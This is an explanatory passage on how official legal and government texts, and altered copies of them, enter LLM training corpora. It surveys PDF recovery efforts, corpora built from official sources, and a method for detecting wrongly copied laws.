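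The length limit mainly affects long documents. A two-page court notice will probably fit, but the 400-page code that sets the deadline may not. The training data can then include a short web page that misquotes the code but not the code itself.

Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) describes an effort to recover such text. The company's team had nearly used up the ordinary web pages in Common Crawl and turned to its PDFs. They downloaded the truncated files again from their original addresses, which worked for 53.5% of them, according to Foppiano. The finished collection has about 3 trillion tokens from 475 million documents. But a new download gets whatever is at the address now, which may be an amended law rather than the version the crawler first found.

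*Olmo 3* reports that the Olmo team's own crawl of academic sites and paper repositories found 238 million different PDFs, of which 108 million remained after text extraction and filtering. A PDF crawl can recover the correct text when the web version is wrong, as with the 2020 article that had "vegetative electron microscopy" in its online abstract but not in its PDF. It can't correct a spun paper, because the journal's own PDF contains the tortured phrases.

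The team converted the pages with olmOCR, a model that reads page images. Similar models have invented words where a page was damaged, so recovering an original can produce a new altered copy. The team also deduplicated the PDFs separately from the web pages, so the software would not have matched an official PDF with an altered web copy.

Other originals are missing because their site loads the text with scripts that the crawler doesn't run, or because it blocks crawlers. People who copy official texts to attract search traffic want to let crawlers in, so blocking can leave a training set with only the copies. A builder can use a crawler that runs scripts, but for a blocked site the builder needs permission to crawl or must get the text directly from the publisher.

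If neither is possible, the surviving copies may still be enough to reconstruct the notice, as the law firm's guide and the newspaper were in the appeal example. Chiesa points out that any such reconstruction leads back only to the latest common ancestor of the surviving copies. If that ancestor already had the wrong deadline, comparing the copies won't reveal the error.

### Corpora that use official sources

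Several recent training corpora get texts from the issuer, which avoids much of the work of identifying the original. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) includes all the plain-text documents available through GovInfo's data service, along with American patents and the official record of British parliamentary debates. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) uses legal and administrative texts from the French government's legal information office. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) includes Dutch and Belgian laws and official announcements, and its builders collected most of their new material with public bodies, archives and courts.

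Copyright is a major reason for these choices. *The KL3M Data Project* (2025) relies heavily on American statutes, court decisions and government documents because they are exempt from copyright. *MixtureVitae* (2025) adds about 11 billion tokens from the websites of American governments below the federal level, partly because of what it describes as a low legal risk. It takes these pages from datasets based on Common Crawl, so they could include hacked pages or faulty translations that getting the texts directly from the issuer would avoid.

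Adding official texts to an ordinary crawl leaves the altered copies in place. A builder who has the official version could look for them by searching the crawl for pages that share much of its wording, listing the differences, and checking those that change a number, a date or a word such as "within". Waight and colleagues' search for Chinese scripted news shows that the matching step is feasible for a whole training corpus. A similar search for laws would find nearly perfect copies with one wrong word, but few heavily spun copies and almost no translations.
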